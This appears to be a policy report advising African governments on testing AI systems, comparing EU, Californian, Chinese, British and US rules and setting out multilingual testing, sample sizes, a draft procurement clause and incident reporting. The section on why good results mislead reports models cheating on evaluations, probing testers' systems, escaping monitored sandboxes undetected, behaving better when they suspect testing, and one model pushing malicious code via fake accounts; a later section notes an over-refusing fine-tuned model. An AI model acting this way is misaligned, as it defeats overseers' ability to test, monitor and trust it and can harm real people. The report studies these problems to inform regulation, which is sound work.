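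The pass marks are crude, though, because a service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and an answer containing an insult counts the same as one containing a lethal dose. A health ministry would need a separate and much stricter limit for answers that could kill someone. The provider also builds its own question bank, so it could easily train the model on the questions.

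### Who tests, when, and with how much access

The provider knows its model best but also has the strongest reason to want a good result. Because nobody else can test a model early in its development, most rules still start with the provider's own evaluation and then add some form of outside check.

The EU's Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators, with two exemptions. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. In a region with few evaluators, the second exemption could excuse most signatories. A drafter who copies it should at least require signatories to prove that they searched for an evaluator.

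Two recent evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, show how outside testing works in practice. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, a connection that lets testers' software send questions to a model, and could see the model's written reasoning. METR ran only a few tests itself. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. The agreement was unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest. But METR states that Anthropic could review and edit its summaries for both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 before METR approved them. A rule can forbid such edits and let the provider correct factual errors in a separate reply.

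METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026 and concern an early snapshot of the model, which Anthropic released 47 days later. A developer can change a model considerably in that time, so a duty to test "before release" should also require the provider to state which version the testers saw and what it changed afterwards.

One test before release is rarely enough. California requires a transparency report with each new frontier model and each substantially modified one. Signatories of the EU Code send the EU's AI Office a report before release and update it as risks change, at least every six months for their most capable models. Smaller changes also matter for deployers. A telecom firm that rewrites its chatbot's standing instructions or adds a language may change the chatbot's medical advice without changing the model. A yearly retest would catch unannounced changes.

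The access testers need depends on what they are testing for. To count how often a medical model recommends the wrong dose, they need only the version patients will use and a promise that the supplier will not change it during testing. To test for dangerous capabilities, they need a version with its safeguards switched off, because criminals may find a way around the safeguards. To examine whether a model hides its intentions, they need its written reasoning and preferably its internal activity. No small ministry will get all of this from a foreign developer, and a clause that demands it will probably go unenforced.

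### What to publish, and what a bad result triggers

Publishing everything about an evaluation would ruin some tests, because developers could train on the questions. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon during a test would also serve as instructions for making one. Publishing scores, methods and the version tested carries little of either risk. California lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they have to describe what they removed and why.

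The consequence of a bad result should be fixed in advance, because a company with a launch date will otherwise be tempted to explain the result away. It can be something short of a ban, such as a limit on use or access. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to everybody, with safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity work, and gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1. Under the EU Code, a provider that finds an unacceptable risk must take corrective action immediately, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In a hospital, the obvious response is to return to the old procedure until the tool passes.

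| Choice | EU: Article 55 and Code | California: SB 53 | China: security assessment | UK: voluntary testing | US: voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Four named risks; safeguards | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own method | Training data, answers, refusals | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, behaviour | Mainly security risks; a classified cyber benchmark |
| Who tests | Provider, plus outsiders with two exemptions | Developer, which must disclose any outsiders' role | Provider, or a firm it hires | AI Security Institute | Government testing centre and security agencies |
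| When | Before release; regular updates | At each new or substantially modified model | Before public launch; after important updates | Before and after release, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" |
| Testers' access | "Adequate"; the Commission can demand more | No rule | Regulator can demand explanations of data and algorithms | By agreement | By agreement |
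| What is published | Summaries where necessary; full report goes to the AI Office | Framework and transparency report | List of registered services | Selected findings | Framework still secret |
| After a bad result | Corrective action; possible fine | Developer must follow its framework; possible fine | No registration | Nothing automatic | No public rule |

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

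The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 for new models and will gain them in 2027 for older ones, a timetable that SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* sets out. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. California's law took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Neither authority appears to have announced a penalty for a missing or poor evaluation by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how thorough an evaluation must be to satisfy them.

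AI services in China must pass an assessment before they can operate, so the requirement takes effect before anyone is fined. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, which shows that a state can run such assessments at scale. Outsiders can't judge from this count how safe the services are, because the regulator publishes the names of those that passed but not their scores.

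Britain's system for testing AI models depends on companies volunteering them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's science ministry, tests leading models "before and after deployment", according to a government factsheet, but it cannot compel a company to submit one. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was a first for the company and that only American organisations had access. The gap was temporary, as the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model that same week and later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Still, a government with one of the best testing teams in the world did not get to test a major model and had no power to require access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK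 safety testing body*, describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

American testing is also voluntary, and much less visible. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre in August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The centre's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, provide for evaluations before release.

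President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the first trusted partners receive the model. The Federation objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider to catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the work. The same objection applies to any country where one ministry writes the test, runs it and buys the product.

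The order expressly gives no power to require licences or permits (Alston Privacy, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*), though Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner could not establish whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) presents as a threat to the centre's independence. Under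 these conditions, an African ministry cannot plan around the centre's results.

### Why a good result can mislead

Test scores depend on how hard the testers try. A model with a search tool, a place to run code and ten attempts at a problem will solve more than the same model with a single attempt. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 models, notes that better tools and set-up consistently raised scores. This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score counts as a pass, because a provider can pass by making little effort. In reliability tests, providers want a high score and may report their best run out of many.

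Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the questions circulate on the internet, they end up in training data, and a model may recall the answers. Even with secret questions, a test stops distinguishing between models when all of them score close to 100%. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good, as the American benchmark shows.

Some models cheat on evaluations, and a score obtained by cheating doesn't measure the ability the testers meant to test. UK AISI found attempts at cheating across its capability evaluations and regards its count as a lower bound, since its monitor may miss some. In one case, the institute had misconfigured a test, leaving it with no solution. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

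Small samples can also miss rare failures. If a chatbot answers 300 test questions with no dangerous replies, its true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. (This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions.) At that rate, a service that answers 200,000 patients a year would give about 2,000 of them dangerous advice.

A model may suspect it is being tested and behave better as a result, and of the problems with evaluation, this one has the least satisfactory remedy. AISI reported on it on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's pre-release tests to track how easily overseers can catch a model that does something undesirable. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according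 to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or how often it acted differently as a result.

In another experiment, the institute had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The institute used a version without safeguards and excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those runs, roughly 16% ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. So monitoring after release, the natural fallback when a model may recognise that it is being tested, is also becoming less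 reliable, though AISI still considers it useful.

Anthropic's own figures give some idea of how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters. For a sample of test transcripts, the company used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates in which direction the awareness pushed the model, or how far. The objection is fair, because a regulator needs both estimates to decide how much to trust the rest of the results.

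A model's written output does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Experts also disagree about how to interpret good behaviour when models often suspect they are being tested. After Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real developer during a British test, newer models did better in follow-up work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

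### What a rule can still demand

Legislators can require enough information for a reader to judge how much weight an evaluation result deserves, and they can treat good and bad results differently. They cannot require a test that proves a model safe.

The testers' effort is the easiest thing to record. A provider can state the exact model version, the tools it gave the model, the number of attempts per question, the hours its staff spent and every run it discarded. A regulator who sees that a company spent only two days on a weapons test will know to give a low score little weight. The rule can also require that at least some questions be new to the provider and that questions be replaced after use.

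A regulator that suspects a model behaves better when it is being tested can ask for paired runs. The tester gives the model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once made to look like ordinary work, and reports any difference in behaviour. If the model behaves equally well both times, the regulator can put more trust in the result, although a sufficiently capable model may recognise both versions as tests. Few health ministries will need paired runs for a symptom checker, because its dosing errors mostly come from gaps in medical knowledge. They matter far more for AI agents that run software or move money.

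Bad results deserve more weight than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the incident with the real developer in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. The law should therefore not let a supplier void a failed test by arguing that the model had identified it as a test.

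These limits also make a ministry's contractual right to switch off a service more valuable, since 300 questions will miss some failures.

### Three options for a region with few testers

An African testing body that ran its own full tests could choose its own questions and would not have to trust anyone else's answers. It would first need access, and Britain's experience in September suggests that a developer may refuse even a well-equipped ally. It would also need a safe place to test, because testing for cyberweapons without adequate safeguards may cause the kind of incident the tests are meant to prevent. After agents in one of its cyber evaluations took action against real people, UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests. It resumed most work only around 1 October 2026, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating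 dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an effort by several of its teams, with help from the national cybersecurity centre, that few AU members could match.

**Accepting foreign results** is a form of regulatory reliance, in which one regulator uses another's assessment to reach its own decision. It needs only a small office with a few staff trained to read evaluation reports. Developers' reports are public, and a state could ask for more through an agreement between institutes. According to UK AISI, Britain has such a partnership with Australia to share research findings, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June 2026. However, foreign tests may not cover local uses. A British or American evaluation of a model's weapons knowledge applies quite well in Lusaka, because the chemistry is the same, but it doesn't measure whether a reseller's chatbot understands a mother who describes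 a fever in Bemba. Foreign results may also stop coming, as those from the American centre have.

Under **acceptance plus a local supplement**, the country relies on foreign results for dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It tests only the finished product, in local languages and on the work it will do, because nobody abroad will test that. These local tests need nurses, teachers or loan officers more than AI researchers, and testers use the ordinary product, so the developer's permission matters less. The local tests can't show whether a model helps with bioweapons, so the country depends on others for that, but few countries in the region could find this out for themselves under any of the three options.

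For most African states, the third option seems clearly the best because it spends scarce money where a local tester knows more than a foreign one. The case for full tests is stronger at the continental level, where one team could serve every member state, though even that team would do well to start as a partner of an existing institute. If foreign results were no longer available, the supplement would still protect against the most common harms, but the need for a continental team would become much more urgent.

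### A draft clause

The clause below puts the third option into a procurement rule. The supplier pays for the test but does not choose the tester, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a supplier hires its own evaluator. The clause's seven paragraphs address the seven questions in order. "The Office" stands for whichever existing body has the staff, such as a health regulator or a data protection authority. Drafters should change the numbers to suit local budgets.

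1. The duties in this clause fall on any firm that supplies an AI system to a public body.
2. The clause covers systems that advise patients, help decide on loans or benefits, or help direct the police, including any replacement supplied under the same contract.
3. The supplier must give the Office all evaluation results for the underlying model that the developer has published or is free to share, and state which version they concern. It must also give a tester chosen by the Office access to the finished product for 20 working days, without changing it. The tester puts at least 300 questions that the supplier has not seen to the system in each language of use, and records the version, the settings, the number of attempts and any sign that the model recognised the test.
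4. From 1 January 2028, the supplier must meet these duties before a public body first uses the system, before any change of model, language or safeguards, and at least once every twelve months.
5. The tester reports to the Office within ten working days of finishing. The supplier may attach a reply but may not edit the report. The Office publishes a summary within 30 days and keeps the questions secret.
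6. The Office sets the pass marks before testing begins, with a separate limit for answers that could cause death or serious injury. A public body may not start to use a system that fails, and must suspend a system already in use within two working days. A supplier that hides or falsifies a result loses the contract and may not bid for public AI contracts for two years.
7. The supplier pays a fixed fee to the Office, which pays the tester. The finance ministry funds the writing of new questions and a repeat test of one system in ten.

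## Testing models in local languages and local uses

A model that has passed its tests in English should also be tested in every other language of use, because it may not know as much, or behave as well, in Swahili, Hausa or Zulu. A supplier that has to pay for a test of 300 questions in each language will probably object that the model has already passed in English. But models learn from text, and there is far less text in Hausa than in English, so they make more mistakes with both words and facts in Hausa. Developers also do most of their safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers, cites evidence that this training can degrade in other languages.

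Other failures come from local conventions. Many Swahili speakers count the hours from dawn, so *saa mbili asubuhi*, literally "hour two in the morning", means 8 a.m. A chatbot that reads it as 2 a.m. will tell a patient to take a tablet six hours early, and testing in English will not reveal the mistake.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) describes earlier studies in which AI models produced more false claims and had weaker safeguards in African languages than in English. Researchers have since tested newer models and found that the gap now depends heavily on the model.

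### How large the gaps are

The broadest recent test covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, prepared about 1,000 test prompts in each language, with harmful and harmless requests set in the same local situations. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded 2,500 examples from each of ten models. These are the scores of five of them, out of 100:

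| Model | Handling of risk, English | Handling of risk, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, adapted for African languages | 77.4 | 55.1 | 73.8 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

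GPT-5.6 Luna handled risk almost as well in the African languages as in English. Its grader came from the same model family, which may have helped its score, but its lead over the small models is too large to be mainly due to that. If a reseller replaced Luna with Llama 3.1 8B to save money, the score would fall by 23 points in English and by more than 64 in the African languages. These drops are a good reason to require a new test before any change of model, as the draft clause does.

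A low score doesn't always mean that a model gave harmful help. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their reply was garbled or incomplete. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, refused all 500 harmful prompts it was given in Hausa. But an automated grader rated 96% of the refusals as low-quality Hausa, and the model scored only 26% for helpfulness on 200 harmless prompts. A ministry choosing a chatbot by refusal rate alone would have missed that this one was safe mainly because it could barely use Hausa.

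Further training on 3,000 corrected Hausa examples made the model's refusals more fluent, but the model also refused about 40% of the harmless prompts. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused harmful requests less often in seven African languages than in English, mostly because more of their replies were irrelevant to the request.

Many products have a second model that checks conversations and blocks harmful ones, and these filters also do worse in African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as filters. Its 2,307 test items, in ten languages, are based on questions by 155 experts in six countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. The paper reports F1, a score that falls with both missed violations and false alarms. DeepSeek-3.1 scored 98 out of 100 when the rules and the conversation were in English.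 It scored 81 when both were in African languages, and no other model scored higher in that test.

### The joint testing exercises

Kenya has tested models alongside richer countries through an international network of AI safety institutes. American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first exercise in November 2024. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) presents that exercise as a proof of concept. Kenya took part in the second and third exercises.

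The second exercise, in February 2025, aimed to develop a shared, better way to test models across many languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They worked in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safety rules.

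In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human graders judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Answers in other languages were generally a little worse than those in English, within about 10–15%, but on privacy the English answers were worse than those in some other languages. Both models are now old, so the lessons about method are more useful than the scores.

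Translation caused problems from the start because literal versions kept English names and foreign references that no local user would type. Canadian graders found that some Cantonese prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so under Canadian law. The Kenyan team found that some Kiswahili answers mixed in English, repeated the prompt or addressed a different question.

Automated grading was also not fully reliable, as the AI grader disagreed with people on 19% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the grader accepted because of the warning. One Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), yet the grader recorded no refusal. Four Korean reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

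The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools such as email. Its strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website, or completed a harmless task safely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Kiswahili the larger model passed 51% of the tasks and the smaller one 20%. The larger model sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

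The organisers warned that 156 tasks were too few for firm comparisons. With so few tasks, the larger model's Kiswahili result has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so it is not clearly different from the model's 46% average across languages. Some failures also had nothing to do with safety. For example, if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent could not finish the job.

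The two automated graders disagreed with the Kenyan graders on 38% and 42% of the Kiswahili tasks. In the second exercise, human graders could see the automated verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced them. For the third, the organisers moved the verdicts to a separate sheet, a simple precaution that any tester can copy. Akinode and colleagues found that the reliability of automated grading also varies between African languages. Their main automated grader agreed with native speakers on 80% of Swahili replies but only 57% of Amharic ones. The network, now called NAAIMES, has since published advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

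### The plan for 25 languages

In August 2025 Segun and colleagues proposed benchmarks for more than 25 African languages as part of a continental early-warning system. The system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, including in languages such as Oromo that few people monitor. The benchmarks would measure its accuracy and fairness in each language, but the proposal did not list the languages or say how many questions each would need. Testing this system is a different task from testing a health chatbot, though the same native speakers could do both.

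UbuntuGuard, TukaBench and AfriGuard have all appeared since then. Together they cover 14 African languages, counting Twi as a form of Akan. Segun co-wrote AfriGuard, whose list of harms draws partly on the 2025 proposal. A larger version, AfriGuard-XL, adds material from 40 countries but has not had the same checks by native speakers.

The number of languages covered overstates the progress. UbuntuGuard translated its material by machine and discarded translations with low quality scores. This reduced the Igbo test from 388 items to 98 and the Chichewa test from 144 to 39, and it removed Tumbuka altogether. The languages that the translation software handled worst therefore had the fewest test questions, although models may well struggle with them too.

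All three benchmarks also began with English text. The AI model Grok 3 wrote the situations and prompts for AfriGuard, and native speakers checked them and corrected the translations. This is a sensible way to produce 1,000 prompts per language on a research budget, but it will miss problems like the Swahili clock. None of the benchmarks measures whether a medical chatbot recommends the right dose, so a health ministry will have to build that test itself or with neighbouring countries. Wiaterek and colleagues propose a permanent regional task force to build the expertise for evaluations specific to Africa.

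Google.org helped fund AfriGuard, which also tests Google's models, and Google led the project that collected UbuntuGuard's original questions. The funding doesn't make the results wrong, but a public testing programme should have money from other sources.

### Running a local test

A small team can run a useful test of a health chatbot in six steps.

1. Nurses and pharmacists list the questions that patients ask and the mistakes that could hurt them. Before testing starts, they write down what counts as harmful, such as any dose above the safe maximum.
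2. Native speakers write the prompts as patients would type them, with the usual spelling, dialect and borrowed English words. A translator then puts the prompts into English for comparison. The set should include harmless questions, as China's test does.
3. The tester puts every prompt to the finished product, with the same version and settings in each language, and repeats some prompts because answers can vary.
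4. Two native speakers grade each answer separately, without seeing each other's grades or an automated score. They mark it as good, harmful, a refusal or useless. The last label covers garbled, off-topic and wrong-language replies, which could otherwise count as safe.
5. The tester measures how often the graders agree, and a third grader settles the disagreements.
6. The report gives the number of harmful answers, the number of prompts and the margin of error for each language.

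Writing the prompts locally makes them realistic, but a Hausa test and a Zulu test will then contain different questions, so evaluators cannot use the scores to rank a model's performance in the two languages. Translating each set into English lets them compare the model's performance in each language with its performance in English on the same questions. A regulator that also wants a ranking can add a common set of questions and have native speakers adapt it.

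The agreement check needs some care because harmful answers are rare. Suppose two graders don't read anything and each mark 4% of answers as harmful at random. They will still agree 92% of the time, simply because both mark most answers as safe. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is about 0 for the careless graders and 1 for perfect agreement. If two graders each mark 4% of answers as harmful and agree on 98% of all answers, kappa is about 0.74, which is reasonably good. A low score usually means the definition of harm is vague or one grader needs more training.

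### How many questions, and what they cost

Suppose that 2% of the chatbot's answers are harmful in English, and the regulator wants to know if the rate is as high as 6% in Hausa. The usual choices are 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of prompts needed in each language is:

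n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.06, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the chosen significance and power. The squared sum is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.076 and the divisor is 0.0016, so n is about 373.

The 300 questions in the draft clause would detect this rise about 71% of the time, which is tolerable for a minimum. Smaller differences need much larger tests. For example, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 prompts per language. A regulator should therefore decide how large a difference matters before setting the number of prompts.

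If the graders found 8 harmful answers out of 373 in English and 22 out of 373 in Hausa, the Hausa rate would be 5.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.9% to 8.8%. The measured difference between the languages would be 3.8 percentage points, and the true difference could plausibly be between 0.9 and 6.6. The regulator could be fairly confident that the chatbot gives harmful answers more often in Hausa, but not about how much more often.

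Testing 373 prompts in each of 25 languages produces 9,325 answers. If one person grades each answer and takes three minutes, the grading takes about 466 hours. Azime and colleagues paid participants more than the average daily wage in their countries. The costs below assume $10 an hour, a round figure that a ministry should replace with a local rate.

| Design for 25 languages | Grading hours | Cost at an assumed $10 an hour |
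|---|---|---|
| One grader per answer | 466 | $4,700 |
| Two graders per answer | 933 | $9,300 |
| Two graders, and a third for the 10% of answers on which they disagree | 979 | $9,800 |
| Two graders, with 735 prompts per language | 1,838 | $18,400 |

The second grader doubles the cost but is worth paying for, because without one nobody can tell how reliable the grades are. The table covers only the answers in the 25 languages. If each language has its own questions, each also needs its own English comparison, which adds 9,325 answers and doubles every figure in the table. If all the languages share one set of questions, 373 English answers are enough, which take each grader about 19 hours.

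The larger sample of 735 guards against false alarms. With 25 comparisons at 5% significance, a regulator should expect about one false alarm even if the chatbot works equally well in every language. Dividing the 5% by 25 removes most of that risk but nearly doubles the number of prompts. A regulator could use fewer prompts by running the smaller test first and repeating it, with new questions, only in the languages where the chatbot appears to perform worse.

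Writing the questions costs more than grading the answers. If a native speaker needs 15 minutes to write and check each prompt, 9,325 prompts take about 2,330 hours, which costs about $23,300 at the same assumed rate.

An automated grader would reduce the cost of grading, but its mistakes make the test less sensitive. Suppose it misses one harmful answer in five and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The true rates of 2% and 6% will then appear as 6.5% and 9.5%, and the test will need about 1,280 prompts per language instead of 373. If the grader makes more mistakes in Hausa than in English, it can also create a false gap between the languages or hide a real one, and a larger sample won't fix that. An automated grader is still useful for choosing which answers people should read first, as long as they also read a random sample of the rest.

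Neighbouring countries can share much of the work. A Swahili test could serve Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and a Hausa test could serve Nigeria, Niger and Ghana. Nurses in each country should still check that the medicines and advice match their own health system.

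## Writing a duty to report incidents

Patients will ask a health chatbot questions that no tester thought of, and some of the answers will hurt them. A reporting duty should alert a regulator to these cases before another patient gets the same answer. Such duties are new, and in July 2025 only China and the EU had them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report some incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

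| Rules | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Provider, to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure or a "widespread infringement"; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest |
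| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (largest general-purpose models) | Provider, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
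| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer, to the state | Same definition as California | 72 hours |
| OECD common reporting framework | Whoever a government chooses | Actual harm; the OECD calls potential harm a "hazard" | None |

The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a provider to report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the harm. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system caused the death. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

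The OECD's framework, from February 2025, is a voluntary list of 29 items that governments can use to design their reporting forms. Its main value is that countries that record the same items can combine their reports. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* aims to follow the framework where possible and quotes the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. That definition is slightly wider than the EU's, since it includes breaches of labour and intellectual property rights and serious harm to communities.

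### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due by 2 August 2025 under the AI Act but still seems to be a draft. The Commission published the draft and a reporting form on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The draft has gaps, such as an empty space where the example for medical devices should be.

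The July 2026 amendment kept Article 73's start date but may have left the article with nothing to apply to. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Chapter III contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as well as the duties of deployers. A provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A drafter can avoid this problem by giving the reporting duty and the list of covered systems the same start date.

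Article 55 is further along in implementation. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents under it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can already fine providers of newer models.

### Indirect causes

When an AI system contributes to an accident in a hospital, a nurse or doctor has usually acted on its advice, and the supplier can blame that person afterwards. The AI Act deals with this by covering harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". Under the draft guidance, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. One example is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, causing a doctor to miss a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

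The word "probably" causes trouble when the patient was already very ill. Suppose 40% of patients with a condition survive if doctors treat them at once, but only 25% survive if a triage tool delays their treatment. Out of 100 patients whose treatment is delayed, 75 die, and 60 of those would have died anyway, so the delay was decisive in only 15 of the 75 deaths, or 20%. A supplier's lawyer could therefore argue, for every such death, that the tool probably did not cause it. The Act requires only suspicion for reporting a death, which should defeat this argument, but a drafter can rule it out completely by requiring reports of cases in which the system "may have contributed" to the harm.

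The draft guidance also leaves out harm that results from wrong and unexpected use. This exclusion is fair as a rule about blame, but it lets the supplier decide that the user was at fault and send no report. It seems better to require the report and let the regulator judge who was at fault.

### Harm to rights

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes any breach of EU laws "intended to protect fundamental rights", without requiring the breach to be serious. Read literally, the definition covers a single unlawful rejection by a hiring tool. The Commission's draft narrows this to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. But the draft also gives a single wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm. DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism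 of undefined and vague terms in the definition, and the critics are right about this part of it.

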